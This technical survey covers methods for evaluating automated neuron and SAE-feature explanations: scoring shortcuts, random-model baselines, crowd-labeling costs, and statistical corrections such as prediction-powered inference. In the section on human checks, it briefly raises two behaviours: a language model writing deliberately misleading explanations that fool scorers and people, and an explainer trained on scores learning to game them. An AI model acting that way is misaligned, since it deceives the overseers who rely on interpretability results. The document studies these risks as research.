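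The main test used 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. Each run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. A scorer that accepts every passage gets 0.5, even though it is right on 20 of the 25.

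The flaw is in how the software marks tokens. In an active passage, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In an inactive passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activation in an active passage, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so inactive passages usually get more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for active passages. For one feature, every inactive passage had two marks and every active passage had one, so counting the marks gave the right answer all 25 times.

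Chen wrote a rule that accepts a passage if its number of marks differs from *n*. Given *n*, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without reading the explanation or the passage. The language models that had scored the same runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838. A version that didn't need *n* reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but it was not clearly better on 27 runs from a newer model. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to recreate them with the scoring software.

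Other tests have similar shortcuts:

- **The middle token.** Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation is in the middle. Predicting a high activation there and zero everywhere else gives an average simulation score of 0.73.
- **A fixed position.** The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software always marks the same position in inactive passages. A rule that checks this position reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.978.
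- **The order of passages.** OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest scores 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

The last rule works because simulation scoring rewards a prediction for recognising the right passage, even if it doesn't identify which word matters. For example, suppose we score predictions on the five tokens in the algebra example and a second passage of five tokens on which the neuron is inactive. Predicting 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second scores 0.42.

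Intruder tests can have a similar problem. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 5,640 trials on features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The automated judge found the intruder 48% of the time when its number of marks made it stand out and 32% of the time otherwise. The difference added only about 3 percentage points to the judge's overall accuracy, because the intruder stood out this way in fewer than a sixth of the trials.

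### What the shortcuts do and do not change

Language models don't necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the data. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that active and inactive passages had the same patterns of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.50, chance level, but Llama 3.1 70B's score stayed at 0.86, so the model had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used another cue, since it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Those passages might also have been harder to judge, though Llama's acceptance rate hardly changed.

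Chen did not show that published rankings of features and SAEs were wrong. He tested this on 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a set of answers instead of writing text. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a correlation of 0.73 with its scores on new passages cut at random points, and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule, so the shortcut had not clearly changed the order of the features. But the test was not very sensitive. When Chen deliberately added the shortcut to about half of a set of 43 features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts.

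The results were also good evidence that scorers can use explanations. On the new passages, Jev scored 0.33 with the right explanations and 0.01 with explanations that belonged to other features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.19 and 0.02 in the same two tests.

Chen recommends four changes:

1. Report the best result that any rule can get without the explanation next to every score.
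2. Cut passages at random points, so that the position of a token gives nothing away.
3. Choose the marks in inactive passages so that they follow the same pattern as those in active ones.
4. For simulation, report separately how well the scorer predicts differences between tokens in the same passage.

A score then counts as evidence for an explanation only if it beats the best such rule with the right explanation but not with a wrong one. The first and third changes require almost no extra work. Lasy and colleagues had already made part of the third change by matching the number of marks, although they still placed the marks at random in inactive passages.

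Scores also depend on the mix of active and inactive passages. Lasy and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted passages that are active with the share of active passages that the scorer accepts. A scorer that accepts every passage gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the passages are active, but only 0.26 when 15% are. An earlier method by Herbst and colleagues had scored above 0.8 for most sub-networks on an even mix of strongly active and inactive passages. In Lasy and colleagues' test, which used 15% active passages and a stricter scorer, the same method averaged 0.38 on one model and 0.31 on another. Chen also cites a 2026 study in which such settings affected scores more than the design of the SAE did, and fuzzing was the least stable scoring method.

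### Good scores for random models

Even if these shortcuts were fixed, another problem would remain. Two 2026 studies, one by Heap and colleagues and one by Korznikov and colleagues, tested scoring methods on networks or features that should mean very little. According to Chen, they found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights, or SAEs whose features point in random directions, score close to ordinary SAEs.

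Even a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, can have features that are possible to explain. It still turns each word into a different pattern of activations, and an SAE can learn to recognise those patterns. A feature might be active only on the word "algebra", for example. The explanation "the word algebra" would then be correct and would deserve its high score, but it would describe only the text, not anything the model learned in training.

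Detection, fuzzing and simulation measure whether a short text can predict when a unit is active. To find out whether the model uses the unit, researchers have to change it and see what happens. In intervention tests by Paulo and colleagues, features from a trained SAE scored clearly higher than features from a random one, especially when the change was strong. They didn't test a random language model, so it is not known whether intervention scoring would also distinguish a trained language model from a random one.

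Comparing a trained model with a random one can also show which findings depend on training. If an SAE scores 0.80 on the trained model and 0.75 on the random one, most of the 0.80 reflects patterns that exist in any text. The comparison takes more computer time but no extra human work.

### The arguments for automating more and for keeping people involved

OpenAI argued in 2023 that automated explanations would improve as models became more capable. This was true at first. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, but Paulo and colleagues later found that those of Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as a person's. More recent gains from size are less clear. In the vision study, versions of Gemma with 4, 12 and 26 billion parameters scored 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33. The captions or the features may have limited these scores, in which case a better explainer would not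 help.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that developers should train specialised assistants to understand other models, because this training can use huge amounts of data and computing power and could produce assistants that do the task better than any person. The essay says an assistant should make claims that people can test, and developers could reward it for how well people answer questions about the model after reading what it says. It adds that another language model could replace the people in this training. Yan and colleagues found that hypotheses that helped a language model often failed to help people, which is a reason to be careful with that replacement.

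Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard and consider language-model judges valid only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's. Chiaburu and colleagues found that other common measures of SAE interpretability mostly did not correlate with each other or with the team's simulation score. They call for tests in which researchers know the right answer in advance. A language model could also write a deliberately misleading explanation that would convince both a scorer and a human reader.

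Human checks matter more when developers use the scores for training, as Paulo and colleagues suggest doing to improve explainers. An explainer trained this way could learn to write explanations that score well but are too long or too broad for people to use. Researchers would then need to repeat the comparison with people, as with the Machine Interpretability Score.

The comparison is fairly quick to repeat. If each judgement takes 0.8 minutes, two people could each repeat a scorer's work on 150 passages in two hours. To find out whether the explanations are useful, researchers would also need to give people a task like the one in the Diplomacy study, which took each participant about 10 minutes.

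## Choosing which images crowd workers label

Researchers test scorers and other proxies against human judgements, so it matters what those judgements measure. In the most common study design, paid workers look at the images that activate a unit most and say whether the explanation fits them. Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection this way. This design is cheap because workers see only a few images per unit, but an explanation that is far too broad can get a perfect score.

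### What the strongest images leave out

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets, and six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They compare three scores. Recall is the share of activating images that match the explanation. Precision is the share of matching images that activate the neuron. The third is intersection over union (IoU), counted here in images instead of pixels.

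| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Workers who see only the activating images can measure only recall. All three of those images show animals, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". The other three photographs count against "animal" because they match it but don't activate the neuron. Precision alone has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalise "dog" for leaving out cats.

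The researchers turned this example into two tests for 18 ways of scoring explanations. They started with the best concept for each unit and damaged its labels. In the missing labels test, they removed half the labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added the concept to random inputs until twice as many had it, which imitates one that is too broad. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ones. The table gives some of the results for real units:

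| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half the inputs strongly activating | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five scores passed, including correlation and IoU. OpenAI's original simulation scores used a mix of strongly activating and random inputs similar to the one in the last row, so they probably penalised broad explanations too little.

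AUC is the probability that a random activating input fits the explanation better than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. Zimmermann and colleagues' two-image test is close to this measure. AUC fails when concepts are rare. If a unit is active on 0.1% of images and the explanation fits exactly those, AUC is 1. If the explanation also fits another 0.1%, AUC only falls to 0.9995, even though half the images it fits don't activate the unit.

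Passing both tests doesn't prove that a score is good, but correlation also did best in a separate comparison on units whose correct explanations the researchers knew, such as output units. Its average score for separating correct explanations from wrong ones was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall.

A unit may be inactive even when its explanation is right, because a feature from a sparse autoencoder may be faulty and miss some inputs that it should respond to. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) separates faulty features from wrong explanations by leaving out the explanation. A language model reads a feature's activating examples and writes similar texts, and the researchers count how often the feature is active on the new texts.

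### The cost of labelling everything

One of the main reasons crowd studies have relied on recall is that it needs labels only for the images that activate a neuron most strongly, whereas correlation needs labels for the whole collection. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to estimate correlation from far fewer labels.

Write *a*ᵢ for the unit's activation on image *i*, and *c*ᵢ for the concept label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A bar means that the program has subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation. For *N* images, the correlation is

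$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

A computer can quickly calculate every activation, so the cost comes from labeling. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images at a time and selected the ones that contained the concept. Each set of 15 cost $0.06 including fees, or 0.4 cents per image. Having three people label all 50,000 images in the collection would cost about $600 for one explanation, and evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million.

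Most concepts are too rare for a small random sample to work, although it would be cheaper. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, there is an 84% chance that a random sample of 180 contains none of them. In that case, the sample can't be used to tell whether the unit responds to the concept.

### Drawing some images more often

Importance sampling avoids this by drawing informative images more often and then correcting for having done so. Let *h*(*x*) be what image *x* contributes to an average, *p*(*x*) the chance of picking it in a uniform random draw, and *q*(*x*) the chance the program actually gives it. The estimate from *n* draws is

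$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The fraction *p*/*q* is a weight, so an image counts a tenth as much if the program is ten times as likely to pick it. The estimate is right on average for any *q* that gives every contributing image some chance of being picked. The choice of *q* only changes how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next.

That variation is smallest when *q* is proportional to |*h*(*x*)|*p*(*x*), because every weighted draw then has the same size, ignoring its sign. For the correlation, this means

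$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

The best images to label are therefore those where the activation and the label are both far from average. The study hasn't collected the labels yet, so the program uses SigLIP's guesses instead. It makes 80% of its draws from the resulting distribution and 20% at random from the whole collection, so that any image can be chosen.

A simpler problem shows why a poor guess does not bias the result. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 images contain an ibex, and we want to estimate that share, which is 1%. SigLIP picks out 1,000 likely images. The program makes 1,000 draws, 80% from the likely images and 20% from the whole collection. Each likely image then has a weight of 0.0249 and each of the others has a weight of 5. The table shows the average result for a good guess and a useless one:

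| | 400 of the 500 ibexes are in the likely images | None are |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" labels among likely images | 322 | 0 |
| "Yes" labels among other images | 0.4 | 2 |
| Weighted total | 322 × 0.0249 + 0.4 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Estimated share | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |

Without the weights, the first column would suggest that 32% of the images contain an ibex.

A bad guess still makes the estimate less precise. In the second column, a single sample might contain no ibexes or four, and each one counts five times. The estimate would typically be off by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for uniform sampling. Even the good guess does no better than uniform sampling here, because the 100 ibexes it misses have such large weights. If all 500 ibexes were among the likely images, the typical error would fall to 0.04 points.

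Estimating the correlation is slightly more complicated because the program must also estimate the average and standard deviation of the labels. This introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

In practice, poor guesses did less harm than in the ibex example. *Beyond Top Activations* divides 2,048 neurons into groups by how well SigLIP detects their concepts, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. The table compares the average error in the correlation, as a share of its true value, for samples of 180 images:

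| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Uniform sampling | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling was no worse where SigLIP's accuracy was close to chance, probably because it also favours images with strong activations, which are known exactly. Sampling by activation alone worked much better than uniform sampling but less well than guided sampling, so it could be useful for kinds of data that no cheap model can label.

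### Combining ratings that are often wrong

About 23% of the workers' answers were wrong when compared with ImageNet's labels. The usual remedy, taking the majority answer of three people, works badly for rare concepts. Suppose 10 images in 1,000 contain an ibex and each answer has a 23% chance of being wrong. The majority would label about 9 of those 10 images as containing an ibex, but would also mislabel about 133 of the other 990 as containing one. A unit that detected ibexes perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.21 with these labels.

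The researchers replaced the majority vote with the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings. The arithmetic is the same as for combining labelling rules, except that every rater has the same error rate. With a 23% error rate, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.77 / 0.23, or 3.35, and each no divides them by 3.35.

The prior, meaning the probability before anyone has rated the image, can be a fixed 5% to reflect that most concepts are rare, or it can be SigLIP's estimate for that image. The table shows the fixed prior and two possible estimates from SigLIP:

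| Votes for yes | Majority vote | Fixed prior of 5% | SigLIP estimate of 50% | SigLIP estimate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Yes | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 2 of 3 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| 1 of 3 | No | 0.02 | 0.23 | Below 0.001 |
| 0 of 3 | No | 0.001 | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |

With the fixed prior, two yes votes out of three are weak evidence, although a majority vote would treat them as a yes. The exact probabilities depend on the assumed error rate and prior. The researchers first used 13% and 1%, which would give a probability of 0.75 for three yes votes and 0.06 for two.

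The program uses these probabilities as labels without rounding them to yes or no. In the ibex example, this would raise the perfect unit's correlation from 0.21 to 0.35. That is still far below 1, so noisy ratings can make good explanations look poor.

Noise is a particular problem after importance sampling because the weights magnify some labeling mistakes. In the earlier example, a mistaken yes on an image outside the likely group counts 200 times as much as a mistaken yes on an image inside it.

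### How much the two techniques saved

The researchers tested importance sampling and the new way of combining ratings in a simulation with 23% of answers wrong. Importance sampling with majority votes needed about 3 times as many ratings as the two techniques together to reach the same accuracy. The new way of combining ratings needed 25 times as many on a uniform sample, and using neither technique required about 40 times as many. Importance sampling alone therefore cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 13, which is most of the total reduction.

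The simulated mistakes were independent and equally likely on every image, as the method assumes. In a second test, nine real workers rated each of 600 images for each of ten neurons in ResNet-50, and the researchers compared the results with ImageNet's labels. The combination again did much better than either technique alone.

They used these results to plan the main study, with 180 images per explanation and three ratings per image. They expected the estimated correlations to be off by about 25% with the fixed prior and 20% with SigLIP's. With SigLIP's prior, a true correlation of 0.20 might come out as 0.16 or 0.24. Much of this error averages out when comparing methods over 100 neurons, but the score for any one explanation is fairly rough.

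| | Both techniques | Uniform sampling and majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per explanation | 540 | about 22,500 |
| Cost per explanation | $2.16 | about $90 |
| Cost of 1,000 explanations | $2,160 | about $90,000 |
| Workers' time for 1,000 explanations | 150 hours | about 6,250 hours |

*Time assumes 15 seconds per set of 15 images, the researchers' estimate.*

Nobody ran the $90,000 study, and the estimated saving has changed a lot. The researchers first calculated that their techniques cut the cost by a factor of 150, from $108,000 to $720. Sampling contributed a factor of about 30, and combining ratings a factor of 5. Their 2025 poster, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, gave a factor of about 60, from $45,000 to $800.

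Even at the new price, crowd labeling is better suited to comparing methods than to screening every explanation. Each explanation takes about nine minutes of workers' time, so 16,384 features would require roughly 2,460 hours and $35,000. An expert could read the same explanations in 218 hours. However, the workers need no expertise, and they test each explanation on images instead of judging whether it sounds right.

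### Mistakes that raters share

The validation data suggest that errors are not independent and equally common everywhere, although this way of combining ratings assumes they are. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that agreement between workers, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.395. If every answer had a 23% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, kappa could not exceed about 0.29. The workers therefore probably tended to make the same mistakes. Some of these may be errors in ImageNet's labels, which would make careful workers appear to be wrong on the same images.

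The researchers also tried a model in which the error rate differs for each combination of image and concept. The distribution that best fitted the ratings had an average error rate of 23%, but it implied that raters are wrong more often than right for about one combination in eight. Asking more people about those combinations would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The more realistic model still gave slightly worse results than the simple one. The researchers suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to tell which images are difficult.

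In the main study, kappa was only 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. Some of the explanations were vague, and one just read "Undetermined Selectivity". The validation study used categories the researchers considered fairly unambiguous, so the real errors may be larger than the 20–25% they planned for. Better raters would help, since kappa was 0.77 when three of the researchers rated images for the ten validation neurons.

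### Which explanations did best

The main study covered 100 random neurons from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. The researchers first used SigLIP to score eight versions of existing methods and kept five for people to evaluate:

- **Linear Explanations** describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, although here the researchers limited it to one concept. It used SigLIP's concept scores.
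- **CLIP-Dissect** chooses a word using CLIP's scores.
- **INVERT** searches for the labelled concept that best matches the neuron.
- **DnD** uses a language model to write a description.
- **MAIA** is the agent that runs experiments before settling on an explanation.

The table gives the average correlation for each way of setting the prior, and the computer time needed to explain one layer of ResNet-50:

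| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, fixed prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 1 hour |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 5 minutes |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 | 1 hour |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 55 hours |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 255 hours |

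Linear Explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests this is because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA sometimes produced the best description of a neuron, but their quality varied more. They also concentrated on the strongest images, which made some descriptions too specific. A study that measured only recall would have penalised those descriptions less clearly than one that also counts weaker activations, because the strongest images usually fit even a narrow description.

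SigLIP's role makes the size of the win hard to judge. It was used to help write the winning explanations, select the five methods, choose the images and set the prior. The winner's lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network with the fixed prior, but it was on both with SigLIP's prior, which also more than doubled the winner's score on ViT-B-16. An explanation chosen to match SigLIP's scores is likely to do well when those scores are part of the labels. Using SigLIP 2 for the prior gave similar results, but a newer version of the same model may well share its errors.

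One other test did not use SigLIP to judge the answers. For each category in three other image datasets, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest to the category's name and measured how well it detected that category. The neurons picked using Linear Explanations detected their categories best on average in all three datasets, but only by a small margin. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, their average AUC was 0.727, compared with 0.726 for those picked using CLIP-Dissect.

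The correlations were low. Noisy ratings probably explain part of this, and many of the ResNet-50 neurons respond to several things, such as one that is active on both trains and invertebrates. ViT-B-16 had some exceptions, such as a neuron that seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, whose explanation scored above 0.5.

The results also suggest when paying people is worthwhile. On the validation data, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation with a fixed prior. The main study collected 540, so its fixed-prior scores may be less accurate than SigLIP's. Combining human ratings with SigLIP worked best between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and above 1,000, leaving SigLIP out of the prior worked better. These thresholds come from ten neurons and familiar ImageNet categories, where SigLIP tends to do well. On specialised images, SigLIP and the crowd workers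 could both be unreliable. The researchers say such studies may need expert raters, who would cost far more than 0.4 cents per image.

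## Correcting a proxy with a small set of human labels

Even at 0.4 cents per image, paying people to test every explanation in a large model would cost too much. A proxy can score all the explanations, but its average may be too high or too low, and the scores alone don't show by how much. Räuker and colleagues suggested analysing proxies statistically. The two examples in their survey show how much researchers can learn this way using only the human labels already in the datasets. Later methods add a small random sample of human judgements, which lets researchers estimate the proxy's average error and correct for it.

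### Groups of neurons compared with random groups

A network is easier to explain if different groups of neurons do different jobs. Normally a person has to decide whether a group has a job of its own. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, describes a study, one of the survey's examples, that measured two stand-ins for this judgement. A group is important if the network becomes less accurate without it, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same thing. The test works like this:

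1. Link neurons that have large weights between them or whose activations are correlated.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to find groups with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest of the network. Split any group that spans several layers.
3. Delete a group and record how far accuracy falls. This measures importance.
4. Adjust an image to activate all the group's neurons at once, and record how strongly they respond. This is one measure of coherence.
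5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

If the clustering meant nothing, the real group would be equally likely to finish anywhere from first to twentieth. It would come first 5% of the time, so a single first place is weak evidence. The researchers therefore combined the results for all *n* groups in a network. If group *i* finishes in place *r*ᵢ, the combined statistic is

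$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{r_i - 0.5}{20}$$

The score averages 0.98 when the places are random. Because it uses a logarithm, a few very good places raise it more than a few very bad ones lower it. For example, four groups that finish 1st, 1st, 19th and 20th score 1.87, even though their average place is about what chance would give.

The statistic for importance was above 0.98 in all four types of network that the researchers tested this way. In VGG-16, it ranged from 1.66 to 2.54 depending on how they grouped the neurons, and deleting a typical group did roughly 30–50% more damage than deleting a random one. In a similar network trained on smaller images, it ranged from 1.15 to 1.56, but deleting a typical group did less damage than deleting a random one. The clustering had found some unusually important groups in that network, but the other groups were not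 reliably important.

Either measure of coherence, used alone, would have led to the opposite conclusion from the other. On the measure that used the adjusted images, the groups in VGG-16 scored between 1.72 and 1.90. On the measure of whether deleting a group hurt some categories of image much more than others, the same groups scored between 0.49 and 0.70, which is worse than chance.

This kind of test can show, without any human time, that a way of grouping neurons finds more than chance would. It can't show what a group does, and it doesn't compare either stand-in with a person's judgement. It is also only a rough guide to single groups, because about 10 out of 200 meaningless groups would still beat all their random counterparts.

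### Rules about a model, with measured accuracy

The other example concerns the common habit of generalising from a few explanations. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) studied a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A standard method called SHAP scores each word from −1 to 1 for how far it pushed the model towards "positive". In one sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader could naturally conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for".

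ExSum turns such a conclusion into a rule that a computer can check. Here the rule might be that any word at least as positive as "memorable" has a SHAP score of 0.48 or more. Each rule gets three measurements:

- **Coverage:** the share of all words that the rule applies to.
- **Validity:** the share of those words whose scores are in the predicted range.
- **Sharpness:** the chance that the score of a randomly chosen word would be outside that range.

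The "memorable" rule covers 1.6% of words and is correct for only 3.1% of them. Lowering the bottom of the range to −0.01 raises validity to 90.4%, but sharpness falls to 28.6%, so about 71% of all words would fit the range anyway. The conclusion about common words like "for" also did badly, with only 64% of them scoring between −0.05 and 0.05. SHAP works by hiding words, and the model's output tended to become more negative when hiding a common word made a sentence ungrammatical.

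Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word. They used 300 sentences to write the rules and another 1,910 to test them. On the test sentences the rules were 89.4% valid, but random scores would have been valid about 75% of the time. They also imitated researchers who draw conclusions from only one, ten or thirty sentences. With ten sentences, only one of the approaches they tried produced a rule that was more than 80% valid.

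ExSum can establish how often a claim about SHAP scores holds on similar text. It doesn't test whether SHAP correctly describes how the model reached its answer. If SHAP is wrong about a model, a valid rule based on its scores will be wrong too.

### Averaging the proxy and subtracting its error

Researchers need some human labels to find out how far a proxy differs from people. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, usually called PPI, for combining a small labelled sample with machine predictions for a much larger collection.

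Suppose a language model has scored every explanation in a collection as faithful (1) or not (0), and people have judged a random sample. Write *s* for a person's answer and *ŝ* for the scorer's. There are *n* explanations with both answers and *N* with only the scorer's. The estimated share of faithful explanations is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \hat s_j)$$

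The first part is the scorer's average. The second is the average difference between people and the scorer on the sample. For example, suppose the scorer accepts 60% of the unlabelled explanations. In a sample of 200, it accepts 122 and people accept 98. The scorer's acceptance rate on the sample is 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60% minus 12 points, or 48%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 49%. PPI lowers this slightly because the scorer accepted 61% of the sample but only 60% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better explanations than the whole collection.

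If we write E for the average over all the samples that researchers might have drawn, then

$$E[\hat\theta] = E[\hat s] + E[s] - E[\hat s] = E[s]$$

The scorer's average cancels out, so the estimate is right on average however biased the scorer is. This holds only if people label a random sample of features. If they label only features that look interesting, they measure the scorer's error on those features, which may be quite different from its error on the rest.

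A bad scorer can still make the estimate less precise. The variance, which measures how much the estimate would differ from one sample to the next, is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat s)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s - \hat s)}{n}$$

With a large *N*, nearly all of it comes from the second term. If half the explanations are faithful and the scorer is right 70% of the time, Var(*s* − *ŝ*) is 0.30, while the variance of the human labels themselves is only 0.25. In that case, researchers would do better to ignore the scorer. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by adding a weight λ:

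$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat s_j\right)$$

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The part in brackets averages zero over many samples, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,\hat s)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\hat s)}$$

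The covariance Cov(*s*, *ŝ*) increases as the two sets of answers move together more closely. If they are unrelated, the covariance and the weight λ are both zero. Researchers usually have to estimate λ from the same labels, which can introduce a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, uses the scorer's error rates. If a scorer accepts 85% of faithful explanations and 15% of unfaithful ones, and accepts 71% overall, the true share of faithful explanations is (0.71 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15), or 80%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference (PPI) has a smaller variance than this method in large samples.

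With very few labels, accepting a little bias can be worthwhile. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the scorer's error rates, but limits them to a range that the labels make plausible. This stops a small, unrepresentative sample from producing an absurd correction. Doing this separately for answers with different levels of scorer confidence gave a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative.

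### An invented example with 16,384 explanations

Here is how the saving might work out for one small SAE. The numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know what share of 16,384 explanations are faithful, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the true share is θ, a random sample of human labels needs to contain

$$n = \theta(1-\theta)\left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2$$

explanations. With half of them faithful, that is 0.25 × 1,537, or about 384.

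The researcher now adds a scorer that is right 85% of the time, whether or not the explanation is faithful. Its answers correlate with people's at ρ = 0.7. Because the scorer's average over 16,000 explanations is almost exact, the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ² = 0.51. The researcher then needs only about 196 labels, compared with about 230 without the weight.

The same scorer helps less when most explanations are good:

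| True share faithful | Share the scorer accepts | Correlation with people | Labels needed without the scorer | With the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 384 | 196 |
| 80% | 71% | 0.62 | 246 | 152 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.51 | 138 | 103 |

The second column shows why the correction matters. In the first row, the scorer's raw average is correct only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. In the last row, the raw average is 12 points too low, and scoring more explanations would not reduce that error.

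In the first row, the researcher saves 188 labels. At 0.8 minutes each, this cuts the work from 5.1 hours to 2.6. Most of the saving compared with the 218 hours needed to read everything comes from random sampling, which doesn't require a scorer. Fuzzing 16,384 features costs about $110, so running a scorer just to save these labels would pay off only if the reader's time cost more than about $44 an hour. The case for using a scorer is much stronger if the scores already exist, or if each human check is a ten-minute experiment, where the scorer would save 31 hours.

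### Why the saving rarely exceeds a factor of two

If the number of machine scores is unlimited, the scorer can at most make the human sample worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can beat this when the labelled items are a simple random sample and both people and the judge give yes-or-no answers. They then asked how large ρ can be when a language model judges another model that is as good as itself or better.

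Let *b* be the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct, and let *A* be how often the judge agrees with the true verdict on those answers. Their theorem states that if

$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore save at most half the labels, even if it scores a billion answers.

The last row of the invented example meets this condition, with the explainer in the role of the evaluated model. The explainer is right 90% of the time and the scorer 85%. Out of 100 explanations, 10 are bad. On average, the scorer rejects 8.5 of those and 13.5 good ones, so most of its rejections are false alarms. Combining the scorer's labels with the human sample gives an estimate only as precise as 1.35 times as many human labels would give alone.

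In the first row, the scorer is right more often than the explainer, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the saving is still a factor of 1.96. Dorner and colleagues also give a limit on the saving for judges that are better than the model they evaluate. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the saving is at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge with half as many mistakes could in principle save up to three-quarters of the labels.

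High agreement between a scorer and people doesn't guarantee that the scorer reduces the number of human labels needed. Suppose that 90% of explanations are faithful and a scorer accepts a random 90% of all explanations. It agrees with people 82% of the time and its average is right, but its correlation with their labels is zero, so it can't replace any of them.

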